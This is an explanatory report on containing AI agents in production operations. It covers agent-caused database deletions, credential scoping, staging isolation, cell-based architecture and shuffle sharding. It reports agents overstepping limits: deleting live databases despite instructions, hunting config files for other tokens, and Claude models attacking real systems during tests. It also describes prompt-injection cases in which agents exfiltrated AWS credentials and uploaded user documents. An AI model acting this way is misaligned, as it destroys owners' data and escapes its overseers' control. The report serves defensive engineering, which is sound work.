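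| DataTalks.Club | Missing: two sites shared infrastructure | Missing | No use: one live system | Missing: the agent made and ran the changes | Snapshots deleted; AWS support helped |
| PocketOS | Present, but the token reached both | Missing: account-wide token | No use: one volume | Missing | Missing at first; Railway recovered the data |
| Personal project, July 2026 | Missing | Missing | No use: one database | Missing | Partial |
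| Cost Explorer | Unknown | Missing, according to Amazon | Unknown; one region failed | Missing, according to the Financial Times | Slow: 13 hours, according to the Financial Times |
| Amazon retail | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly missing | Disputed | Unknown; the longest outage lasted about six hours |

In each of the four database deletions, the system had one live database and the first command reached all of it. A canary would therefore not have prevented the deletions, and a bake time would not have helped because there was no later wave to hold back. Separate environments or narrower credentials could have stopped the commands from reaching live data, and a reliable undo would have reduced how long the damage lasted.

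In the Cost Explorer outage, the boundary between regions may have served part of the purpose of a canary release, since the other regions kept working. Nobody has said whether Kiro's change was due to go to them next. A canary release in China would still have caused a long outage for customers there, because the engineers had to restore an environment that no longer existed.

The retail site is where a canary would have been most likely to help, since Amazon blamed the six-hour outage on a code deployment and admitted that one person's error had spread too far. But Amazon has not published how it rolled out that code. The code may have passed a canary and failed later, as Google Cloud's did in June 2025.

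All of these failures were far smaller than the CrowdStrike outage, partly because the agents in the deletion cases had access to only one company's or developer's systems. That may change as agents take on more operations work. Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea, wants agents to respond first when a live system fails, fixing what they can and calling a person only when they are stuck. An agent in that job would need permission to change whatever might break. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) compares using agents this way to automating a control system with some of the most complex software ever built, and expects strange failures.

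Some on-call work needs much less access. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that Amazon's Kiro team uses to diagnose alarms. The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team can require approval for the rest. In one case it produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes in the middle of the night, and an engineer decided what to do. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but leaving the decision to an engineer limits the harm even if the agent performs poorly. A wrong diagnosis wastes the engineer's time, and it can do worse only if the engineer acts on it.

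### Agents or access controls

Amazon defended Kiro by calling the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon is right that anyone with the same role could have deleted the environment, but its defence doesn't address how likely a person would have been to do so. An experienced engineer fixing a fault in a live service would probably look for something less drastic. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

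Railway puts more of the blame on the agent. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's interface treated the request exactly as it would have treated one from a script, and that the difference was that the agent's action was only loosely connected to its task. He says a person knows why they are running a command and that staging is not production. He adds that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on. In the July 2026 case, however, Claude Opus 5 stopped, checked for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database.

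Most of the parties have a stake in how their incident is explained. Amazon sells Kiro, and Railway's interface had carried out an irreversible deletion without requiring confirmation. Crane, who had given an agent free access to a machine with a powerful token on it, blamed his suppliers more than the model. Grigorev, unusually, blamed mainly himself.

The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. An agent's judgement affects how often it attempts a harmful action, and its access determines how much damage each attempt can do. Access is easier to change, because a system's owner can restrict a token's permissions in an afternoon but can't retrain the model. A token limited to staging would have saved PocketOS's database regardless of why the agent acted as it did.

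How much access is safe still depends on the judgement of whoever holds it. Companies often give senior engineers wide permissions and rely on them not to use most of them. An agent treated as an extension of the engineer, as the Financial Times's sources said Kiro was, gets those permissions without the experience that made them tolerable. The risk is greatest with tools that routinely delete and rebuild resources, because a step that is harmless for a test server would destroy the only copy of a database. Last Week in AWS describes Kiro's change as a teardown and replacement by CloudFormation, AWS's counterpart to Terraform, and Terraform and Prisma did the deleting in two of the other cases.

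### How often agents cause such damage

Nobody has published a count of the changes that agents made to production without trouble, so these incidents are not enough to calculate a failure rate. Six cases in about a year could be alarming or reassuring, depending on whether agents made a thousand such changes or a hundred million. The analyst Holger Mueller told Tech Brew (2026) that "the bar for AI code is the human error rate", but a fair comparison would need both rates for similar work. He also warned that errors could become more widespread if all the large cloud companies used the same coding platform.

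Amazon has the data to compare how often incidents occur with and without AI tools, but has not released it. The company said it had seen no "compelling evidence" that incidents are more common with AI tools, but gave The Register no figures, according to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. Last Week in AWS is scathing about Amazon's response, but doubts that AI coding tools are uniquely dangerous or that Amazon's outages were unusual for a company of its size.

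Most of the available surveys come from companies that sell a remedy. In July and August 2026, Undo, which makes debugging software, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The question covered any AI-written code, including code that people reviewed and released themselves, so the result is weak evidence about agents with direct production access.

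The 81% figure is also compatible with very different levels of risk per change. If incidents happened at random and at the same average rate at all these companies, 81% of them having at least one would imply an average of about 1.7 per company. At that average, a company that made 1,000 AI-assisted changes in those six months would have had about one incident per 600 changes, and a company that made 10,000 would have had about one per 6,000.

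Lists of incidents leave out the times agents worked safely, so they can't show how often agents cause harm. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did harm with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells security products for AI and so has a commercial interest in the problem. Some entries in such lists are also unreliable. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) states as fact that poor review of AI-generated code caused outages at both the online store and AWS, but Amazon denies both claims.

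There may have been more or fewer incidents than the lists suggest. Companies have little reason to publicise a small internal failure, and the Cost Explorer case became public about two months after it happened, only because employees spoke to a newspaper. People may also blame AI for ordinary faults. After a run of large outages in November 2026, Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with its own. According to *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026), Microsoft instead blamed a bug in a July fix, which had been on servers around the world for more than three months before a certain kind of load made them lock up.

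## Keeping an agent's test environment separate from production

An agent working in a test environment can still damage production if it can read a credential, such as a password, key or token, that grants access to production. Before the agent starts work, its owner should therefore list every credential the agent can read, including those the task doesn't require.

### An inventory of what the agent can reach

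Agents sometimes search for credentials without being asked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files and environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) for other tokens. Anthropic's internal incident log also includes an attempt to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database.

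The person making the inventory should log in as the agent, on the machine where it will run, and search for credentials wherever the agent could, including old scripts, other projects' folders and the saved logins of command-line tools. A cloud machine may also receive credentials automatically from its provider, without storing them in any file.

For each credential, the owner then records what it can change, how much of the fleet one call can reach, how fast the change spreads, whether anyone could undo it, and whether it skips the release pipeline. The table below does this for the online shop with 1,000 machines, assuming the shop wants an agent running on an engineer's laptop to fix the checkout page in staging.

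| Credential and its location | What it can change | Reach of one call | Speed | Undo | Skips the pipeline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository token, issued for the task | Proposed edits to the checkout code | Nothing live until a reviewer accepts the edit | Hours, in waves | Return to the previous version | No |
| Staging database password, in the project's settings | Test orders | The staging copy | At once | Rebuild the copy | Yes, but it reaches no customers |
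| Configuration token, in an old script | Any setting of the checkout service | All 1,000 machines | Seconds | Send the old value; failed purchases stay lost | Yes |
| Web domain token, in another project's folder | The address that leads customers to the shop | Every customer | Minutes to hours | Slow, because other networks store the wrong address for a while | Yes |
| Cloud account key, in the engineer's home folder | Servers, databases and backups | The whole business | Seconds | Perhaps impossible | Yes |

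The task needs only the credentials in the top two rows. Removing only the cloud account key would not help much, because the configuration and domain tokens could each still affect every customer. The shop has to move all three out of the agent's reach.

The owner should also look up what each credential permits, since it can allow more than it was created for. PocketOS had created its token to manage web domains, but the token could also delete the production database.

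An inventory goes out of date when the agent gets a new tool or someone saves a new password. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other government agencies, gives the example of a company that checks a purchasing agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker who later takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can modify contracts and approve payments.

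### Separating the environments layer by layer

The simplest first step is to put staging in its own cloud account, because a key for one account normally gives no rights in another. Some hosts also offer separate environments within an account. Abdelwahab explains that on Railway, an administrator can restrict an environment so that other team members can still release code to it but cannot see its variables, logs or configuration. Variables often contain passwords, so this restriction also shortens the inventory of credentials.

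Separate staging and production accounts achieve little if one login opens both. An agent that runs under an engineer's login can access whatever the engineer can, so it needs its own identity that exists only in staging. Agents should not share an identity either. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that attackers can steal tokens that organisations share between agents or never change.

Staging machines should have no network route to production machines, and a firewall should block outgoing traffic from staging except to approved destinations. The firewall also makes it harder for credentials to leak. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that asked it to read a file of AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

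Network rules can't always separate staging from production, however, because both often use the same internet address for the cloud provider's management interface. A rule that lets an agent manage staging servers can therefore also let it use a production key. Anthropic had a similar problem with its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, whose network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service because the product needs it. A malicious file got the agent to use an attacker's key to upload a user's documents to the attacker's account on that service. Anthropic now checks the credential as well as the destination and allows only requests that carry the session's own token. The shop could use the same kind of filter to block production keys.

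Staging also needs its own data, file stores, message queues and accounts with outside services. If the shop's staging copy used the live email service, a test order could send a receipt to a real customer. Anthropic's engineers list mistaking a shared resource for a test one among the main reasons agents take dangerous actions.

Backups belong in a separate account from both test and production, so that a credential that can delete the database cannot also delete its backups. The deletion at PocketOS also made its backups appear unavailable, although Railway separately kept disaster-recovery copies at another site.

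Encryption keys need the same separation. Deleting the key to an encrypted database makes the data unreadable, along with every backup that uses the same key. Staging should have its own keys, and no one who manages only the live database should have access to the backups' key.

### How far a token reaches and how long it lasts

Railway offers four kinds of access. An account token works in every workspace the user belongs to, and a workspace token works in only one. A project token covers one project, and its creator can limit it to one environment. OAuth lets a user grant chosen permissions to an outside application.

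Suppose the shop ran its checkout and its blog on such a host, each with a staging and a production environment. An agent with an account token could delete any of the four environments by mistake. A project token for the checkout would protect the blog, but the agent could still delete the live checkout. Only a token for the checkout's staging environment would protect both live systems.

Tokens can also limit what an agent can do, for example by letting it read a database but not change it. Cowork can open a user's folder with permission to read only, to read and write, or to read and write but not delete. The no-delete option suits many tasks, though an agent can still destroy a file's contents by overwriting them.

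Users often end up with more access than they need because the broadest token is the easiest to create. Abdelwahab concedes this was true of Railway, which is reviewing how it presents the choice of token.

A long-lived token works until someone revokes it, and copies pile up in scripts and settings files. A short-lived token expires after minutes or hours, so an agent that finds an old copy cannot use it. Railway's newer connection for agents has the user log in through a browser and choose which projects the agent can access, and it leaves no token on disk. Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. The virtual machine gets a single-session token that Cowork can revoke without affecting the user's login.

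A broad token is dangerous even if it expires quickly. PocketOS's deletion took nine seconds, so an account-wide token that lasted an hour would allow time for 400 deletions like it. Revoking a token also works only if services keep checking it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns about systems that check permissions once, at start-up, and keep relying on the result.

### Google's rule against standing credentials

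A standing credential works at any time, even when its holder doesn't need it. Google does not let agents use their developers' standing credentials, because a single bad prompt could then bring down services worldwide. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, an agent must instead request access when it needs it, and it receives only the necessary permissions. At the shop, an agent that had to restart a stuck checkout machine would get permission to restart that machine and would lose the permission afterwards.

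Google also requires systems to distinguish agents from people, so that the systems can refuse agents any action reserved for humans and record which agent took each action. The rule is only as effective as the system that grants access, because an agent whose every request is approved has standing access in practice.

Anthropic is less sure that an agent should always have its own identity rather than inherit the permissions of the person it works for. Inherited permissions are often too broad for the task, but an agent with its own permissions may be able to do things that the person instructing it cannot. Anthropic suspects that the answer may be a blend of the two.

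Security specialists call this second problem a "confused deputy". In an example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, an agent that installs updates can write to every file on a company's devices. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs. The shop could avoid both problems by giving an agent only the permissions that the task needs and that the person asking has.

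### Working on a copy and handing over the change

An agent without production credentials usually works freely on a copy of the production environment and hands over a file that describes the change. Automated tests and a reviewer check the file. A separate system then applies the change to production in waves, using credentials that the agent cannot read. In a common version of this process, called GitOps, the file goes into a code repository, and a program such as Argo CD or Flux makes the live system match it.

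Separating an agent's test environment from production fails as a protection if the agent can alter the deployment pipeline. Many teams keep the pipeline's instructions in the same repository as the code, so an agent with permission to edit the code may also be able to remove the canary step, which tries each change on a small part of production first. These teams should require separate approval for changes to the pipeline's instructions.

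The system that applies a change should itself check that the change was approved. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, draw on experience with agents at an X-ray research centre. They recommend that the services that carry out actions enforce their own permissions, and that an agent's memory of an approval never replace the record of it.

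An agent that rewrites a whole configuration file to change one timeout may accidentally alter other lines. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) reduces this risk by having the model specify only which value to change and what the new value should be. An ordinary program then makes that one edit, or makes no change if it can't determine the correct edit. This ensures that the edit matches the request, but the request can still be wrong. For example, the program would still apply the shop's mistaken 200-millisecond timeout.

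Google uses a similar division for emergency repairs. The agent sends a request to a control service, which turns it into a specific plan. Before carrying it out, the service does a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident, and checks for other actions already under way.

Infrastructure files are harder to check before the handover than ordinary code. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) points out that these files have no test suites, so reviewers depend on security scanners, which can give conflicting results. An agent can get better evidence by creating the resources the files define in a test account.

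Yang and colleagues proposed a two-phase method along these lines. In the first phase, the agent tries different approaches in an isolated sandbox. If it has to update all the network gateways in an account, for example, it creates a new gateway in a test account and tries its update plans there. It then writes what it has learned as a program of explicit rules, which other software can check for errors and policy violations. In the second phase, the agent runs the program on the real infrastructure.

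*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as a way to test security repairs on a replica of the target environment. The original proposal is about cloud management in general, and its example uses a new gateway, which would lack any unusual settings the old ones had acquired over the years. Yang and colleagues did not build or test the method. Cai and Yu have since tested a system that simulates repairs before making them (*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, 2026).

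Under the proposal, the agent should also adapt to load spikes and outages during the second phase. Each adaptation takes the agent further from the program it tested, so it would be safer to stop and return to the sandbox when conditions change.

Production can change quickly because, as Li and colleagues note, many people and agents may be working on the same cloud resources without coordination. The provider rejects invalid requests, but a valid request can still be based on an outdated copy of production. The system that applies a change should therefore compare production with the state the agent tested against, and send the change back if they differ.

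### Why telling an agent where it is does not replace a barrier

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests had noticed it.

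Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, mostly blamed the test set-up, arguing that the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had studied the incidents more closely and placed more of the blame on the models. It found biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete the task. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic also regretted its confident claims about what the models had believed, because it had based them on what the models wrote.

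The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. One recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Another stopped when it realised its target was real, but usually continued when researchers reran the test from earlier points. Claude Mythos 5 kept going even when researchers edited the evidence to make the real internet easier to recognise, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a later simulation of one incident, it took seriously harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

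Unlike in ordinary work, Anthropic had instructed the models in these tests to attack and had switched off the usual safeguards. It considers such behaviour unlikely in everyday use. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate. But the set-up error could easily happen elsewhere. If the shop's staging environment had a forgotten route to production, an agent told that it was in staging would have a reason to be less careful with live systems.

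Instructions can still help. Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted targets would probably have kept the models off the internet. But prompts and training affect only what an agent tends to do. Replit's agent, for example, deleted a database despite an instruction to change nothing. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have occurred if the test machines had been offline as intended.

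The owner can test the barrier by logging in as the agent and trying to reach a production database, a production account and an unapproved website. Every attempt should fail. Repeating the test after each change to the network or permissions is worthwhile because an open path can go unnoticed for months. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company did not find it until August.

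### What a staging environment cannot reproduce

Even a completely isolated staging environment will miss some faults, partly because test data usually contain only the cases someone thought of, as CrowdStrike's wildcards did. Copying real data would add unusual cases, but it would also expose customers' names, addresses and orders to the agent and to everyone with access to staging.

The shop could replace the personal details with invented ones, but this may also remove the blank fields and very long names that make software fail. The shop could preserve some of these by keeping the length of each entry and leaving blank fields blank. Even then, a rare combination of purchases might identify a customer.

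Cost limits the size of the copy. Duplicating all 1,000 production machines would roughly double the shop's bill for machines, so suppose it keeps 20 in staging. If ten of the production machines are an older model, a random selection of 20 has about an 82% chance of including none of them. The shop can deliberately include one of the older machines, but only if it knows the difference matters.

Yang and colleagues suggest building virtual clouds that imitate real services, including their billing, so that agents can practise cheaply. Virtual clouds would make experiments safer, but they could reproduce only the behaviour that their builders knew to include.

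Production load is also hard to reproduce in a test environment. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that taking a cell out of service may be low-risk under normal conditions but high-risk when a region is at its busiest. A staging environment with little traffic would show only the low-risk case.

Some faults appear only after many requests. Suppose a new version of the checkout fails on one payment request in 100,000. A staging test with 1,000 similar requests has about a 1% chance of triggering the fault, and the shop would need about 300,000 requests to raise that chance to 95%. A canary that receives 5% of the shop's 10,000 requests a minute handles that many in ten hours. On average, three of them would fail, and the shop would still have to notice the failures.

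## Dividing production into independent cells

Some faults will get past any staging environment, so an operator also has to limit how far they can spread in production. One way is to divide the service into cells, each serving its own share of the customers. With 50 equal cells, a fault that stays in one cell reaches 2% of customers. Keeping it there takes work, because cells that look separate often share a login system, a naming system or a source of configuration.

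### How a cell works

AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship. Each cell contains everything the service needs to run on its own, such as a load balancer (which spreads requests over servers), the servers and a database. The total number of servers can stay the same. The online shop could divide its 1,000 checkout machines into 50 cells of 20, and each cell would handle about 200 of the 10,000 payment requests a minute.

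A thin layer of software, the cell router, sends each request to the right cell. It chooses the cell by a partition key, a value included in almost every request, such as a customer number. A good key divides the work so that few requests need data from more than one cell. Customer numbers work well as a key for the shop's orders but not for its stock levels, which matter to every customer. The shop could solve this by giving each cell its own share of the stock to sell.

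The simplest way to assign customers to cells is to divide the customer number by the number of cells and use the remainder. This needs almost no stored data, but going from 50 cells to 51 would move about 98% of customers. A table listing every customer's cell avoids that, though it can grow very large. AWS describes a compromise in which the router sorts customers into tens of thousands of fixed buckets and a small table lists the cell for each bucket. A 51st cell would then take over about 2% of the buckets, and customers in the other buckets would not move.

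Every cell depends on the router, so a router fault can affect every customer. AWS recommends keeping the router as simple as possible and describes a design in which the router holds the customer map in memory, so it can keep working if the control plane fails. An agent that works on cells should not have permission to edit the router or the map, because one wrong edit could send every customer to a cell that has none of their data.

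Cells should not call each other directly. If cell 7 slows down while other cells are waiting for its answers, their requests pile up and they slow down too. When a request needs another cell, AWS suggests sending it back through the router.

### Maximum size, and moving customers

Each cell has a maximum size, so the operator adds cells as the service grows instead of enlarging existing ones. This makes testing practical, because the shop could load one cell until it failed and learn its safe limit, whereas simulating the whole shop at its busiest would cost too much. The maximum has to be large enough for the biggest customer. If a customer outgrows it, the operator can dedicate a cell to that customer or divide the customer's work by a second key, such as the department.

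Dividing a system into 50 cells might not reduce the total harm, because there could be 50 times as many failures, each a fiftieth as large. AWS argues that the total falls because operators know each cell's limits and can diagnose and repair a small system faster, but it gives no measurements. The benefit also depends on the kind of harm. Confining a fault to one cell is much better if the fault deletes orders, but if a failed payment succeeds on the second try, the shop might prefer a few failures for every customer to a complete outage for some.

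To move a customer, the operator copies the data to the new cell while the old copy remains authoritative, makes the new copy authoritative, redirects requests to the new cell, and deletes the old data. The danger is that the data may change during copying. GitLab, which hosts software code, is preparing to move customers from one large installation into cells. Its *Organization Data Migration Feature Parity Phase 1* treats a move as unsafe while anyone is writing to the customer's data. GitLab plans to compare checksums, which are short values calculated from the data, in both cells before it switches the routing.

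A move between cells requires access to both at once, so a fixed program in the control plane is better suited to it than an agent with general permission to edit both.

### Shuffle sharding

Shuffle sharding gives each customer its own combination of servers, which limits harm without requiring complete cells. In the eight-server example in AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*, ordinary sharding divides the servers into four fixed pairs and assigns a quarter of the customers to each. If one customer sends a request that crashes servers, that customer's pair fails and a quarter of all customers lose service.

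With shuffle sharding, a customer can have any two of the eight servers, which makes 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 possible pairs. Suppose customers are spread evenly over those pairs and the troublesome customer uses servers 1 and 4. When both fail, the other customers fare as follows:

| Customer's servers | Number of pairs | Share of customers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 and 4 | 1 | 3.6% | No service |
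| Either 1 or 4, plus a working server | 12 | 42.9% | Service continues if the customer's software tries the other server |
| Neither 1 nor 4 | 15 | 53.6% | None |

Only one customer in 28 loses service completely, compared with one in four before. Without retries, though, the customers in the middle row would see about half their requests fail.

The advantage grows quickly with the number of servers. Amazon Route 53, which translates website names into network addresses, assigns each customer's domain to four of 2,048 virtual name servers, which allows about 730 billion combinations. AWS ensures that no two domains share more than two servers.

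Shuffle sharding is less useful against a faulty change that spreads from server to server. If the change had broken four of the eight servers when the operator stopped it, six of the 28 pairs, or 21%, would have no working server, and another 57% would have only one. If it had broken all eight, everyone would lose service.

Shuffle sharding also provides no clean boundary for limiting an agent's credential, since in this example every server handles customers from seven different pairs. AWS warns that the technique is harder to use with servers that store data, and advises using it inside a cell, never across cells.

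### Cloudflare's customer groups, and who goes first

Cloudflare has divided Workers, its service for running customers' own programs, into independent copies for different groups of customers. One copy handles only free customers, and Cloudflare updates it first. The least critical groups get updates sooner and more often, and the most critical get them more slowly. In one seven-day period in 2026, Cloudflare began more than 50 Workers deployments, often starting one while earlier ones were still rolling out. If a change broke traffic, Cloudflare expects it would now affect only a small percentage of free customers before an automatic rollback. The company plans to extend this approach to many more systems.

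Cloudflare deploys to free customers first, so they experience most of the faults. If one deployment in 200 were bad and Cloudflare always caught it in the first group, free customers would experience a fault about every four weeks, with none reaching paying customers.

There is a reasonable case for this. Someone has to go first, and paying customers fund the service and probably lose more money on average when it fails. Free customers also get improvements and fixes earlier. But the price of a customer's plan is a poor guide to how much harm an outage would do. A food bank or village clinic may use a free plan because it can't afford a paid one, and an hour's outage could hurt its users more than it would hurt a large retailer. Free customers also bear the risk every time, and may not know it.

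The rollout order seems fair if customers know about it, if people who rely on a free site for something urgent can ask for a later place, and if the company takes the first risk itself. Azure invites customers into its canary regions, which meets the first condition better than a rule based on price. The shop could start with a cell for its own staff and then rotate which customer cell goes next, so that no group of customers always takes the early risk for the others.

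### Slack's migration

Slack, the workplace messaging service, moved to cells because of a network fault. It ran most of its core systems in one AWS region, spread over several availability zones, which are isolated data centres. On June 30, 2021, a faulty link disrupted traffic between one zone and several others for 48 minutes. The link later returned to service and failed again for nine minutes.

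The zones should have contained the fault, but a single user request could cause hundreds of calls to servers in any zone, so users everywhere saw errors. Engineers could see which zone was faulty, but Cooper Bethea, who led the migration, recalls in Tern Stories' *We Should Be Able to Drain an AZ* that they hesitated to take it out of use because this would have removed a third of Slack's capacity and they had never practised it.

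Slack spent a year and a half changing its most critical services so that each one communicates only with servers in its own zone. Load balancers in other regions decide which zone receives each user's requests. Engineers can now "drain" a zone by sending new requests elsewhere, aiming to move as much traffic as possible within five minutes. They can also return traffic in steps of 1% to check that the zone has recovered. Draining a zone became a routine, weekly exercise.

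This flexibility requires spare machines. If one of three equal zones is out of service, the other two must each carry half the traffic instead of a third, so the company needs 50% more capacity than its normal load requires.

Slack's zones have to share data, because engineers can move a user's requests to another zone only if that zone can still reach the user's data. The zones are therefore not cells in AWS's strict sense. The design confines a network fault or a bad program to one zone, but it would not protect the other zones from an agent that deleted messages from the shared database.

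### What defeats cells

An October 2025 outage in Virginia, one of AWS's largest regions, shows how separate copies of a program can fail together. DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, has a name in each region, and programs use DNS, the internet's naming system, to look up the network addresses for that name. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a program called the DNS Planner regularly produced a plan of which load balancers the name should point to. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, applied the plans. They ran independently in three zones so that one could fail without stopping the others.

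On the night of October 19, one Enactor was unusually slow. At the start, it had correctly found that its plan was newer than the one in force. While it worked through a long list of names, another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then replaced the new plan for the region's main DynamoDB name with its own outdated plan, which the clean-up deleted. The name now pointed to nothing, and none of the Enactors could repair it.

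New connections to DynamoDB in Virginia failed for nearly three hours, until engineers restored the addresses by hand. Rented servers already running stayed healthy, but customers had trouble starting new ones until the following afternoon. Some load balancers also lost capacity, because automated health checks failed on new servers whose network settings had not yet arrived. The event lasted about fourteen and a half hours in total.

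The three Enactors were in separate zones, but all of them could write to the same record. AWS had chosen a single plan for the region because that made capacity easier to manage. The shop would have the same weakness if it put an agent in each of 50 cells and let them all edit the one DNS record that directs customers to the shop.

The slow Enactor also made its check too early. A system that compares an agent's change with the current state of production should do so at the moment the change is applied, because another agent may have changed the same setting a minute before.

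Most of the damage stayed in Virginia, and customers who had copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. Shared identity systems spread some of the damage to other regions. Some customers could not sign in to the AWS console for those regions. Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, could not run queries for certain users in any region, because it looked up their user groups through an interface in Virginia. Users whose logins were local to Redshift were unaffected.

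Slack configures its servers with a tool called Chef, which it ran at different times in different zones so that a bad change would reach only some machines at first. But production machines in every zone took their settings from one shared environment, called "prod". Slack's *Advancing Our Chef Infrastructure* explains that a newly started machine fetched the latest settings immediately, whatever its zone, so hundreds of new machines could have started with a broken configuration during a surge in traffic.

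Slack replaced "prod" with six environments, prod-1 to prod-6, and assigned each machine to one of them by zone. A new machine now gets only the version deployed to its own environment.

To find such connections before a failure exposes them, AWS recommends going through each component of a cell and working out what would happen to the other cells if that component failed. The owner should include everything a cell reads at startup, since both Slack's configuration problem and some of AWS's later trouble affected new machines but not those already running.

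### One credential per cell, and a separate coordinator

A cell limits the damage an agent can do only if the agent's credential works in that cell alone. AWS encourages operators to put each cell in its own cloud account, which makes this fairly easy. An agent repairing the shop's cell 7 would receive a credential only for that cell's account. If it deleted that cell's database, it would destroy 2% of the shop's orders, and the other 49 cells would keep working.

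*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes limits of this kind on agents that repair network equipment at a major cloud provider. Each agent can work only on an assigned group of devices, such as those in particular data centres or of a particular type. The system also limits how many devices an agent can affect at once and checks whether other work under way could make the effects worse. Malik, who works on Microsoft's Azure network, reports that no action went beyond its predicted blast radius, but does not say how many actions the agents took.

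If each data centre is a cell, an agent limited to one data centre can harm only that cell, while an agent limited to one type of router can reach every cell that uses that type.

Some changes must eventually reach every cell. A separate coordinator should release them one cell at a time, starting each cell only after the previous one has passed the promotion gate. The agent writes the change but cannot read the coordinator's credentials, reorder the cells or mark a cell as healthy.

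The coordinator can reach everything, so it should be an ordinary program with very few abilities. At the shop, it would only apply an approved change to one cell, wait, and continue or stop. At Slack, a service called Chef Librarian promotes a chosen version to one environment at a time, and a program on each machine then runs Chef.

A bad update to that program could stop Chef from running, which would also prevent Slack from sending out the repair. Each machine therefore has a simple backup job that runs Chef if it hasn't run for 12 hours.

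### The same mistake in every cell

Narrow credentials do not protect the shop if 50 agents make the same mistake in 50 cells at once. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of breaking its own cell. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one cell breaks and practically no chance that all of them do. If the agents are copies that always fail together, there is a 1% chance that all 50 cells break. The average number of broken cells is the same in both cases, but when the agents are copies, failures are rarer and each one takes down the whole shop.

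Copies of a model do tend to fail together. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small language model bet on the answers to two-choice questions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean identical errors. The researchers converted this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

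**effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)**

Ten copies of one model performed like about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 40 copies did hardly better. Ten agents drawn from two models performed like a little over two. These were small models answering questions about common misconceptions, so the numbers do not carry over to infrastructure work, but the formula shows that extra copies add little when their errors are closely related.

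Larger models from different companies also share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Part of this correlation comes from forecasting itself, since an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites more direct evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts. Using one company's model to write changes and another's to review them would help, but less than if the two models made errors independently.

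Releasing a change one cell at a time works even when errors are perfectly correlated, because a change that would break all 50 cells breaks the first one and the coordinator stops. The method is weaker when 50 agents each write their own version, because success in cell 1 is then little evidence that the different edit for cell 2 will work. The shop should therefore have one agent write the change and the coordinator apply exactly that change to every cell.

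Some faults will still affect many cells at once. If an agent gives every cell a security certificate with the same expiry date, all 50 cells will pass their checks and then fail together when the certificates expire. Agents that respond to alarms also need a limit that applies across cells, since 50 copies of an agent might all react to one slow payment service by restarting their cells at the same time.

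### Whether cells are worth the cost

Cells need more spare capacity than a single pool, because a busy cell cannot use a quiet cell's machines. Suppose demand in each of the shop's 50 cells varies independently, with a standard deviation of 10%. To cover a rise of two standard deviations, each cell needs 20% more machines than its average load requires, or 200 across the shop. A single pool would need only about 28 extra machines, because the variations would largely cancel out. Evening rushes that affect every cell would require the same number of extra machines in both designs.

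Cells with equal numbers of customers can also handle unequal shares of orders. If one business customer places a tenth of the shop's orders, the cell that serves it handles about 12% of them. A fault there would do six times as much harm as the 2% figure implies, so the coordinator should update that cell late in the rollout.

The largest drawback is probably the extra infrastructure. The shop would have 50 databases to back up and update, a router to build, tools for moving customers, and separate monitoring for every cell. GitLab began a design proposal for its customer-moving tools in May 2024 and was still working on them in February 2026. One aim in GitLab's *Cells* is to keep the work of running the cells from growing in proportion to their number, which requires a great deal of automation.

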